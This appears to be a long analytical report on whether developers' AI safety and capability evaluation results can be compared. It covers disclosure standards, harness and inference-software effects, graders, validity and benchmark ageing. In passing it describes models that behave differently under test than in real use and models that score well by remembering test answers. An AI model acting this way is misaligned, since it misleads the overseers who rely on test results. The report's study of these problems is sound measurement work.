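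Another criterion covers results under alternative conditions. In an invented example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with additional supporting software. It reaches 63.7% when it also has longer limits and only the best of five answers counts. A reader who sees only one of these figures cannot tell how much of it comes from the set-up. The standard doesn't require developers to run the extra tests, and a developer that ran none can get full credit by saying so and explaining why.

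STREAM assesses the report, not the quality of the tests in it. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that a model report can meet their standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to notice the flaws. A high STREAM score therefore means that an expert could judge how informative the results are, but it is not evidence that the model is safe.

### Three model reports compared with STREAM

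Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently scored most tests, and all three authors then settled the disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human or automatic graders, and the comparison counted 23.

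Sixteen of these criteria were met at least in part, and eight in full, by at least one of the three reports on at least one test. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. The counts for individual tests were much lower. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

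The companies also left out different information. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model solves problems that arise in laboratory work on viruses. Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, and the other two did the reverse. Readers therefore could not judge both the precision and the practical meaning of any model's result.

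OpenAI's result on this test shows how one such setting can hide a difference between models. OpenAI asked for a single correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find all the correct choices. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may no longer have been able to distinguish the two models, and it hid a nine-point increase on a test of a dangerous capability. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. OpenAI named the format in its report but did not explain how it might affect the result.

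Adding missing information can create new mismatches. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart of six results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level on the other three, which the company's comparison with its own older models could not have shown. But the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did, so their scores on that test are not directly comparable. Reed and colleagues note this under the chart.

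The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the average developer probably disclosed less. Because all three appeared before STREAM, the comparison can't show whether companies would report more with the standard. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed.

### Audit Cards

STREAM covers the test in detail but includes little about the people who ran it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format that fills this gap. An audit card states who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. It should also give the reasons, assumptions and limitations for each of these. That information would help readers interpret a case like SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, because a finding of no danger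 after four days is weaker evidence than the same finding after 20 days.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators, dated 2023 to 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) for each point. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that the company had no fixed format. As with STREAM, the scores measure only openness, so a report would get full marks for review if it said that nobody had reviewed the work and justified this.

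### The case against full disclosure

The most serious objection to such formats is that the details could help someone do harm. A report that names the pathogen, the question and the prompt that produced a useful answer is close to a set of instructions. Even a vaguer report may alert an attacker to a possibility they had not considered. Published test items can also get into the training data of later models, which makes those models' scores on the test unreliable.

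Disclosure also takes time when developers have little of it. They write model reports shortly before a release, often with several teams under pressure. Reuel and colleagues point out that earlier documentation forms duplicated work and that few developers adopted them, so their own tool collects information that is already public. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria. This seems right for facts the developer already has, such as the number of test items or the sampling temperature, but it is less convincing for human baselines, which require recruiting and paying experts.

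Finally, some details are commercially valuable, so a company that has found a better way to get results from its model has a reason not to explain it to competitors.

One reply is to give some readers more detail than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information from biological tests into three tiers. The public would learn the research question, the general method, the models tested, a sample task, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, would also receive the full threat models, detailed methods and the techniques used to raise the model's performance. Training data, private test sets and a model's specific weaknesses would go only to those who need them, mainly the developer and, where appropriate, the government.

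Most of this is reasonable, and the public tier would improve on the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined, none of which contained a sample question. But the tiers keep elicitation techniques from the public, and these are among the facts a reader most needs to compare two scores. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted the techniques made public and that there was no consensus. It suggests publishing a rough substitute, such as the number of hours the developer spent on elicitation. Readers would at least see if one company had spent ten hours and another a thousand.

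The tier of an item can also depend on the result. According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders should be able to check the claim and there is less to hide. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. There is a good security reason for this, but it means that the public could compare only harmless models in detail. Developers, whose industry body wrote the proposal, would also largely decide what is too sensitive to publish.

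McCaslin and colleagues offer a safeguard against abuse of this discretion. Under STREAM, a developer can omit a sensitive detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms this in the model report. The public still cannot compare the two scores, but the institute might be able to if every developer gives it the same details.

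### Differences that disclosure cannot remove

With complete disclosure, a reader could correct for some of the differences in the SWE-bench Verified scores. If developers published the result on every task, anyone could recompute the scores on the tasks that all the developers used. OpenAI's 477 tasks and the 489 used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet have at least 466 in common. STREAM requires developers to report the number of items and explain how they chose them, but not to report the result on each. The collection of test runs behind the audit by Reuel and colleagues has a format for results on single items. Unequal numbers of runs are easier to correct for, since a confidence interval can take account of them.

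Nothing similar works for tools, reasoning or safeguards, so someone has to run the test again. To compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly with Claude Sonnet 4, a reader would need the older model's score without its planning tool, which no description of the tool provides. A standard correction would not help either, because the same change affects different models by different amounts. Anthropic's high-compute method added 6.9 points to one model's score and 7.5 to a related model's, and it could have added two or fifteen to a competitor's.

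A format can make this less necessary by requiring developers to report results under several conditions, a practice STREAM encourages. The more conditions each developer reports, the more likely two reports are to share one. But if developers choose their own conditions, a match depends on chance, and a developer that expects to compare badly can avoid one. To guarantee a match, a rule would have to name at least one condition that every developer must include.

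## If every developer runs the same scenario, are the results comparable?

Suppose a rule does name one condition that every developer must report, with the same items, harness, limits and scoring. Aster and Birch, the two invented developers, test their models under that condition. This time the test measures capability, so a higher score is better. Aster's model scores 62 and Birch's scores 66. Each company then runs the same items on the harness it built for its own model, and Aster's model scores 80 while Birch's scores 70. The companies can report both pairs of scores honestly, even though the two pairs rank the models in opposite orders.

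### A simple model of a score

One can think of a score as a sum of four parts:

score = ability + harness effect + fit + random error

Ability is what the model would score on average across many reasonable harnesses. The harness effect is how many points a harness adds or removes for a typical model. Fit is the further gain or loss for this model on this harness, for instance because the prompts resemble those it saw in training. Random error is the variation between repeated runs. The table shows one set of values, without random error, that would produce the scores above.

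| Model and harness | Ability | Harness effect | Fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster, common harness | 70 | −5 | −3 | 62 |
| Birch, common harness | 68 | −5 | +3 | 66 |
| Aster, own harness | 70 | +6 | +4 | 80 |
| Birch, own harness | 68 | +1 | +1 | 70 |

On the common harness, both models lose the same 5 points, which does not change the gap between their scores. But fit favours Birch by 6 points, so Aster scores 4 points lower despite its true 2-point lead in ability. With the companies' own harnesses, Aster leads by 10 points, mostly because of its better software.

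More items or more runs would reduce the random error but not the error from differences in how well each model fits the harness. Using more harnesses would reduce that error. If the effect of fit on scores typically varies by 3 points from one pairing of model and harness to the next, the gap between two models on a single common harness has an error of about 4.2 points from fit alone. Averaging over four unrelated common harnesses would halve it.

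Dividing a score into four parts is a simplification. Scores cannot exceed 100, so the parts do not simply add up near the top of the scale, and "ability" depends on which harnesses count as reasonable. A reader also cannot recover the four parts from a published score. To estimate the fit, someone has to run several models on several harnesses.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The harness terms can be much larger than in this example. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions and must work out each game's goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players. The non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the test, published results for GPT-6 Astra from two harnesses on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider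 Adapter harness.

The two differ in what the model can remember. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it grows long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
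|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The adapter was also cheaper at maximum effort, at $17,332 against $26,098. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra on the adapter, with reasoning effort set to none, beat Astra on the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points.

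Oddly, in the Standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. Chance may explain part of this, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the figure to use for comparing models. Every model gets the same minimal interface, with all the information it needs to solve each game, and has to choose what to write down. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The news site The Decoder reports an earlier reason, that the test should measure the intelligence of the model and not of the people who build a system around it. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1%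 on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI had made the case for the other figure in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh on each turn, although OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. (The leaderboard uses games that are not public, so the 38.3% is not comparable with the 7.8%.)

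OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra make the explanation more credible. The dispute is largely about whether the harness suited the model. A harness that discards hidden reasoning puts a model at a greater disadvantage if its training relies on that reasoning, even when every company's model is tested the same way. The testing may also have differed between companies. According to The Decoder, the main disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features already present in Anthropic's interface.

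The Standard harness also left some conditions open. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model at high effort, the only setting ARC Prize tried on this test because the testing window was short. That score is therefore better compared with Astra's 54.8% than with its 62.7%, though even this comparison assumes that "high" means much the same at Anthropic as at OpenAI. ARC Prize's testing policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, but each of the 12 Astra results in the table cost more than $17,000.

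### Inference software

A rule that prescribes the harness may still omit the layers beneath it, such as the inference software that loads a model and generates its answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five openly available models on six inference programs. They used four tests, covering mathematics, science, factual questions and programming, and kept the model weights, prompts, hardware and randomness setting the same.

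This gave 20 combinations of a model and a test. The median gap between the best and worst programs was about 3.3 points, and the largest was 16.6. The largest gap came from a small version of DeepSeek's R1 model, which solved 78.5% of the mathematics problems when run with the reference program and 61.9% when run with one called Ollama.

Most of the extreme gap came from default settings. Ollama penalised the model for repeating words and added a marker to the start of every prompt. Removing the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the marker raised it by 7.4. These were separate experiments, so the gains can't be added together. The marker made no difference to another model, Qwen3 4B, whose prompt format does not use one.

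A careful rule could specify such defaults, but the remaining differences would be harder to remove. The programs round numbers and order their calculations differently, and a tiny difference early in an answer can change everything the model writes after it. On the science test, individual changes of this kind shifted scores by up to 3.5 points, in no consistent direction. That test has only 198 questions, so 3.5 points is a net change of seven answers.

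Despite these shifts, the models ranked in the same order as on the reference program in 19 of 20 combinations of program and test. But most of the models' scores were far apart, and the one reversal was between two models with similar scores. Readers most need a common test when scores are similar, and leading models often have similar scores. The finding most relevant to safety results is that the R1 model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards varied by 8.9 points between programs.

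*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on fit because it covers every combination of three models, five programs, six tests and four groups of settings. Each model had only about a billion parameters. The table shows the average size of the change in scores, up or down, when the researchers replaced the reference program and switched off random sampling.

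| New program | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 0.1 points | 0.0 points | 2.5 points |
| LangChain | 4.9 points | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Ollama | 5.5 points | 1.0 point | 1.1 points |

If a regulator required every developer to use vLLM, a piece of software for running models, the results would barely change for the Llama and Gemma models but would change for Qwen. When each such program used its own default settings, Masoudian and colleagues attributed about 39% of the resulting variance to the programs themselves. The rest came from random sampling and from the defaults, which can differ greatly. One program stopped after 16 tokens, roughly a dozen words, while another set no limit.

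Both studies used small models that anyone can download. A large developer runs its own model on its own servers, presumably with software that suits the model, so the worst effects may not arise there. They could arise when a regulator runs an openly available model itself, which would put that model at a disadvantage against one its developer hosts. Outsiders usually cannot control the software that runs a hosted model. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, the exact model identifier, the date and every setting, and repeating important tests later in case the provider has changed something.

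### Computing resources

When a model acts with tools, the computer it works on is also part of the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks require a model to write programs, install software and run checks. The test's designers recommend how much memory and processing power to provide for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six setups, from strict enforcement of these amounts to no limit.

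The model scored 6 points higher without a resource limit than with a strictly enforced one. Up to about three times the recommended amounts, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, technical failures fell by only 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 because the model could now solve tasks that it could not solve with less memory.

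One task requires fitting a statistical model to data. Some AI models first install many standard software packages, and under tight resource limits the computer runs out of memory before they write any solution code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. The resource limit therefore affects which approach succeeds. Anthropic found that resource limits affected several of its own models in the same direction but by different amounts. It did not test other companies' models rigorously.

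The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Anthropic attributes the smaller effect to SWE-bench tasks being less resource-intensive.

A rule has to specify both a limit and how to enforce it. Terminal-Bench had published its recommended amounts, but Anthropic's system stopped a task the moment it exceeded them, while the system behind the official leaderboard let tasks exceed them briefly. Anthropic recommends a guaranteed minimum and a separate, higher ceiling for each task. Until testers standardise the limits and their enforcement, it would be sceptical of leads of less than 3 points on these tests unless the set-ups are documented and match.

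A rule may be unable to control some test conditions. Anthropic noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when it is busy, though it did not measure the effect. A developer can avoid this problem by reserving computers for its tests, but an outside institute cannot easily do the same. The same model could therefore score lower when an institute tests it than when its developer does, even if both follow the same written procedure.

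### The automatic grader

Many test questions have no single correct answer, so another AI model grades the responses against written criteria. Such a grader can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. If a share *p* of the answers is harmful, and the grader catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *w* of the others, the reported rate is

reported rate = p × c + (1 − p) × w.

Suppose that 10% of answers from Aster's model and 5% of answers from Birch's are harmful, and that the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured rates will be 13.5% for Aster and 9.25% for Birch. Both are too high, but the order is right. Now suppose that Birch's model often explains at length why a request is dangerous, and that the grader mistakes some of these explanations for help. If it wrongly flags 10% of Birch's harmless answers, Birch's measured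 rate rises to 14%, slightly worse than Aster's, even though its true rate is half as high. The problem is again one of fit, because the same grader is less accurate on Birch's answers than on Aster's.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to check automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. They may also use several graders and measure how often these agree, or use human grades to correct the automatic ones statistically. For comparisons between developers, the human-graded sample should include answers from every model, because a grader that is accurate on average can still be biased against one of them. The sample also needs to be fairly large. With 200 harmless answers from each model, the difference between wrongly flagging 5% of one model's answers and 10% of another's would be only about 1.9 standard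 errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The grader also runs on inference software, so it has the problems described above. Masoudian and colleagues decided against using the original automatic grader for one of their tests because its results could depend on the software that ran it.

### Common scoring, different purposes

The International Network advises keeping scoring common but letting the purpose of the evaluation determine the prompts and settings. This advice comes from its first best-practice document, which it completed around the time of its 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If developers used different scoring rules, the comparison would reflect differences in how the answers were judged rather than in the answers themselves.

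A tester should hold prompts and settings constant to compare two models under the same simple conditions, but look for each model's best set-up to learn what a determined attacker could do with it. For a buyer, the most relevant conditions are those of the product, since the International Network also advises that tests resemble real use as far as is practical.

A disclosure rule serves all of these readers. Underrating either model is equally bad in a ranking, but when a test measures a dangerous capability, underrating is usually worse than overrating because the developer may then release the model with too few safeguards. Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards for models that scored above 90% on some test of cyberattacks, and a model showed the same gap as Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The model would score well below the threshold on the common harness but above it with its developer's memory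 features.

Results from best elicitation are also not fully comparable, because they depend on how hard each developer tries. A rule could standardise the effort instead of the prompts, for example by giving every developer the same number of practice items, hours and tokens to find a good set-up. This would make the set-up fit each model better without letting richer companies search more. It would not remove differences in skill, and outsiders would find the hours hard to verify.

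The guidance also covers only some of the tests that a safety disclosure needs. It is for outside evaluators running automated tests, mostly of capability. It excludes tests of safeguards, of how a model is inclined to behave, and of models that act with tools. The International Network says that many of the guidance's practices still apply to tool-using models, but that these models raise further issues, such as harness design. UK AISI says its next round of work will focus particularly on them.

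Two institutes can follow the same guidance and still get different results for the same model. If they obtain an openly available model from different hosting companies, one host may run a compressed version, allow it less text at a time or format its prompts wrongly. The International Network therefore suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This is a good way to catch faults, but an institute that looks for them only when its results are lower than the developer's will tend to agree with the developer. It should investigate surprisingly high results just as carefully.

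### Reporting both results

ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses on its leaderboard, each with a label. A disclosure rule could do the same by requiring one result on a common harness and another on the developer's own. Aster would report 62 and 80, and Birch 66 and 70. Birch's model scores higher on the common harness, while Aster's scores higher when each developer uses its own. Aster gains 18 points from its own harness and Birch only 4. That could mean that Aster has built excellent software or that the common harness suits its model badly, and the two scores alone cannot show which.

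The main danger is that people will compare results from different test setups. TNW says that reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, and admits that its own coverage did so without mentioning the different setups. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. ARC Prize had labelled both results clearly, so labels are not enough when other people repeat the figures. A rule could require developers to quote their results on both setups whenever they quote either, although it could hardly bind the press.

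A rule would also need to define a developer's own harness. The vendor of Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the kit's harness, against the official 30.16%. If the claim is roughly right, a near-perfect score on a freely chosen harness is weak evidence of which model is better. One sensible restriction would be to allow only general features that the developer already offers to customers. This would admit Astra's memory features and exclude software built for the test (a later section covers deliberate tuning). Even so, Epoch AI notes that using leading products such as Claude Code makes results harder to reproduce, though testing the most advanced capabilities requires them.

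Reporting both results also costs more. The 12 Astra results cost about $360,000 at the prices ARC Prize reports, two thirds of it for the Standard harness. A large developer can easily afford this, but a small developer or a public institute may not be able to. A rule could limit the expense by requiring only one effort setting per harness, but it would have to specify the setting or a budget, because developers don't all mean the same thing by a label such as "high".

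The common-harness result is the better starting point for ranking models, but the measured effects of software and computing resources suggest that readers should give little weight to a gap of a few points. For a dangerous capability, a regulator should use the higher of the common-harness result and the developer's own, because a model that scores 80 on any legitimate harness has that capability whatever it scores elsewhere, and an attacker may find an even better harness. If a developer reports a lower score on its own harness than on the common one, it probably did not try very hard.

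## Does a fixed scenario measure the right thing, and for how long?

If a rule made all developers run a test in exactly the same way, any gap between two results would reflect only the models, and readers could rank the models on that test. How much the ranking reflects risk would depend on what the test measures, and a test that measures the right thing this year may not in two years.

### Construct validity and external validity

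*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the quality a test is meant to measure. Testers can't observe harmlessness directly, for example, so they count something else, often refusals. Construct validity is low when that count is a poor indicator of harmlessness, as with the model mentioned earlier that refuses every question about suicide.

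External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) gives the example of a model that can find errors that testers have added to published laboratory protocols, but may still be unable to help someone work out why an experiment failed. The two abilities may overlap, but success at the first is not direct evidence of the second. In Batalis's view, a test can be well designed and still not support the broader claim.

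The most direct check on external validity is to compare test results with behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which certain models that reason a lot about what a tester wants (a problem discussed in a later section) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test made them look worse than they were. But models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. That is fairly encouraging for a disclosure rule, because it suggests that a test can rank models correctly even when the rates it measures are inaccurate. A regulator could not, however, use such a ranking to determine whether a model misbehaves less than 1% of the time.

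Construct validity is harder to check, because there is no true value to compare the score with. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria from psychology. Tests of the same quality should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different qualities should give different ones (discriminant validity). If models' scores on a new deception test closely followed their mathematics scores but hardly followed their scores on other deception tests, the new test would probably be measuring general ability. Before prescribing a test, a regulator could look for such patterns by running it alongside existing tests on a few dozen models.

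### How often benchmarks meet these criteria

Test designers often skip such checks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares itself with tests of similar qualities | 35.2% |
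| Compares its setting with a more realistic one | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The second row includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Even by that low standard, a regulator looking for a ready-made test would find that almost half come without any argument that they measure the right thing. Among the benchmarks with a definition of what they measure, 47.8% had a contested one. This problem may be worse for safety tests, since Bean and colleagues single out tests of alignment, which often target qualities such as harmlessness.

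The choice of items can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics test that reuses questions from an exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, so the score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

A second expert checked only 46 of the papers in the review, and the two experts agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out tests that companies developed and released without peer review, which include many of the tests in model reports.

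### What refusal rates and single prompts miss

*Building strong safety evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. The definition covers users who mean no harm, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug. A refusal rate is of little use in such cases, because the safe response is an accurate answer. Ryan reports that Anthropic thinks a flat refusal is seldom the best response in biology and cybersecurity either. The model should help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the operational details.

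Single-prompt tests miss harm that develops over a conversation. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, relays Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and react to each answer. The tested model fails if any of its responses is inappropriate.

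If its failures were independent, a model that responds well on 99% of turns would get through a 20-turn conversation without a failure only 82% of the time. The rate could be lower in real conversations, because a user who wants something harmful escalates.

Simulated conversations make the test more realistic but less uniform. Since the simulated user reacts to the answers, no two models face the same conversation. A rule could prescribe the simulator and its instructions, but not the words that each model receives. Birch's model might then do better than Aster's partly because its cautious first answers lead the simulator to give up early. The same caution might also deter human users, or the effect might be a quirk of the simulator. The fit between a model and a harness raises a similar problem.

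A refusal rate can also exaggerate risk. If a model complies with a harmful request but supplies only what a web search would have found, it adds little danger. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did something similar for romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. It split each request into a series of innocent-looking questions and compared the models' answers with what a web search provided. Splitting the requests drew out more help, but the models of the time still gave minimal practical assistance. Openly available models gave substantially better assistance once their safeguards had been trained away.

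A common index launched in December 2026 shows how much a designer may have to leave out to get comparable results. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five tests into one score, which is higher for models that refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones of the same type. The company, which evaluates AI models, ran the tests itself and had results for 56 models at launch. It limited the index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with self-harm, child abuse, or biological or chemical attacks. It left out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context.

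That was a reasonable choice for a first version, and Artificial Analysis plans to cover more. So far, though, the index covers parts of only two of the five risk areas in the taxonomy published with it. A buyer can use it to see which model more reliably refuses to help with a weapon, but a model that flatters or manipulates its users could still rank first.

A designer who wants to include contested questions can at least mark them. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, labels each answer as safe, unsafe or disputed. A rule prescribing such a test could require the disputed share to be reported separately, so that the ranking would not depend on how the regulator resolved questions that are still disputed elsewhere.

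### How a scenario ages

A test is saturated when most models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Anthropic reported how often several of its 2025 models responded appropriately to single requests that involved clear risk: 97.2% of the time for Claude Opus 4.1, 98.6% for Opus 4.5, 98.7% for Sonnet 4.5 and 99.3% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 failed half as often as Opus 4.5 (0.7% against 1.4%). But with 1,000 requests per model, the minimum Anthropic suggests for tests of this kind, that gap would be only about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Separating Opus 4.5 from Sonnet 4.5 would take roughly 100,000 requests per model.

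A score near 100% on a safety test may mean that the models have become safe in that respect, or that the requests are too easy. The second possibility is one reason to add longer conversations. Saturation is more clearly a problem on a test of a dangerous capability. A low score on such a test can help show that a model lacks the capability, but once every new model scores near the top, the test can no longer rule out the danger for any of them.

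A test also becomes less relevant as people use models differently. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many early evaluations treated the model as a chatbot that answers a user's question. Models now run programs, use other software and work through long tasks. A rule from the earlier period that prescribed 200 written requests would still produce comparable figures, but the test would not detect a model deleting a customer's files.

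A test can become outdated as models improve, even if its use has not changed. OpenAI finds that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI therefore has to keep improving the realism of its tests and checking that the results still match behaviour in real use.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Some items are faulty from the start, but testers may notice only once models are good enough to expose the faults. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, even though human reviewers had checked all 500 tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. It concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding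 ability and stopped using it. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because models did badly on them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The share is presumably lower among the other 362, since models often solved them. However, auditing failures is a poor way to find the opposite fault, checks so lenient that they accept wrong solutions, because models would pass those tasks.

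Even 82 faulty tasks are enough to distort a ranking, because if the leading models solve nearly all the sound tasks, their order would depend mostly on the faulty ones. A model could do well on those by guessing what the check required or by remembering the published solution, and the test was not meant to measure either.

With published results for every task, anyone could also drop the faulty ones and recompute all the old scores. A model that solved 400 of the 500 tasks, including 20 of the 82 faulty ones, would see its score rise from 80% to 90.9% (380 out of 418). This keeps past results comparable without any new runs, but it also brings every model closer to the maximum, so the repaired test saturates sooner.

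### Keeping the scenario or changing it

A regulator who keeps the same test can compare this year's models with last year's, but the test gradually loses validity. If the regulator changes the test to restore validity, the new scores are on a different scale. Regulators of cars and investment products have had to revise their prescribed tests. Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who adapts an old benchmark document the changes and report how results on the two versions differ.

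A regulator can connect two versions of a test by running some models on both. Suppose it replaces version 1 of a capability test with a harder version 2 and runs three models, called anchors, on both. Aster's model was tested only on version 1, and Birch's newer model is tested only on version 2.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor A | 60 | 40 |
| Anchor B | 70 | 52 |
| Anchor C | 80 | 64 |
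| Aster's model | 75 | Not run |
| Birch's model | Not run | 61 |

The anchors' scores lie on a straight line:

version 2 score = 1.2 × version 1 score − 32.

Aster's 75 therefore corresponds to 58 on version 2, which puts Birch's model 3 points ahead. A reader comparing the published scores directly would have concluded that Aster was 14 points ahead.

Real anchors would not fall exactly on a line, and the conversion adds error. If every score in the table has a standard error of 3 points, estimating the line from three anchors adds an error of about 3 points to Aster's converted score. The standard error of Birch's lead is then almost 6 points, compared with about 4 if both models had taken the same version. Using more anchors would reduce the error added by the conversion.

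The method also assumes that both versions measure the same ability and that Aster's and Birch's models follow the same line as the anchors. The second assumption is doubtful when the anchors are old. Openly available models make convenient anchors because no company can withdraw them. But if they score 40 to 64 on version 2, the line is only a guess for a new model that scores 90. A rule could address this by requiring each developer to also run its previous model on the new version.

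The other method is to keep some items. Suppose version 2 contains 50 items from version 1. Aster's old model scored 75% on version 1, and its new model scores 70% on version 2. On the 50 shared items, the old model solved 36 (72%) and the new one 42 (84%). The new model is probably better, and its lower total comes from harder new items. The evidence is weak with so few shared items, because the 12-point gain has a standard error of about 8 points if one treats the two results as independent.

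This method doesn't require access to old models, as long as someone kept their results on individual items. Its main assumption is that the shared items are as hard for a new model as they were for the old one. That may be false, because those items have been in circulation longest. If Aster's new model solved five of them only because it had seen the answers in training, its real gain is 2 points, not 12.

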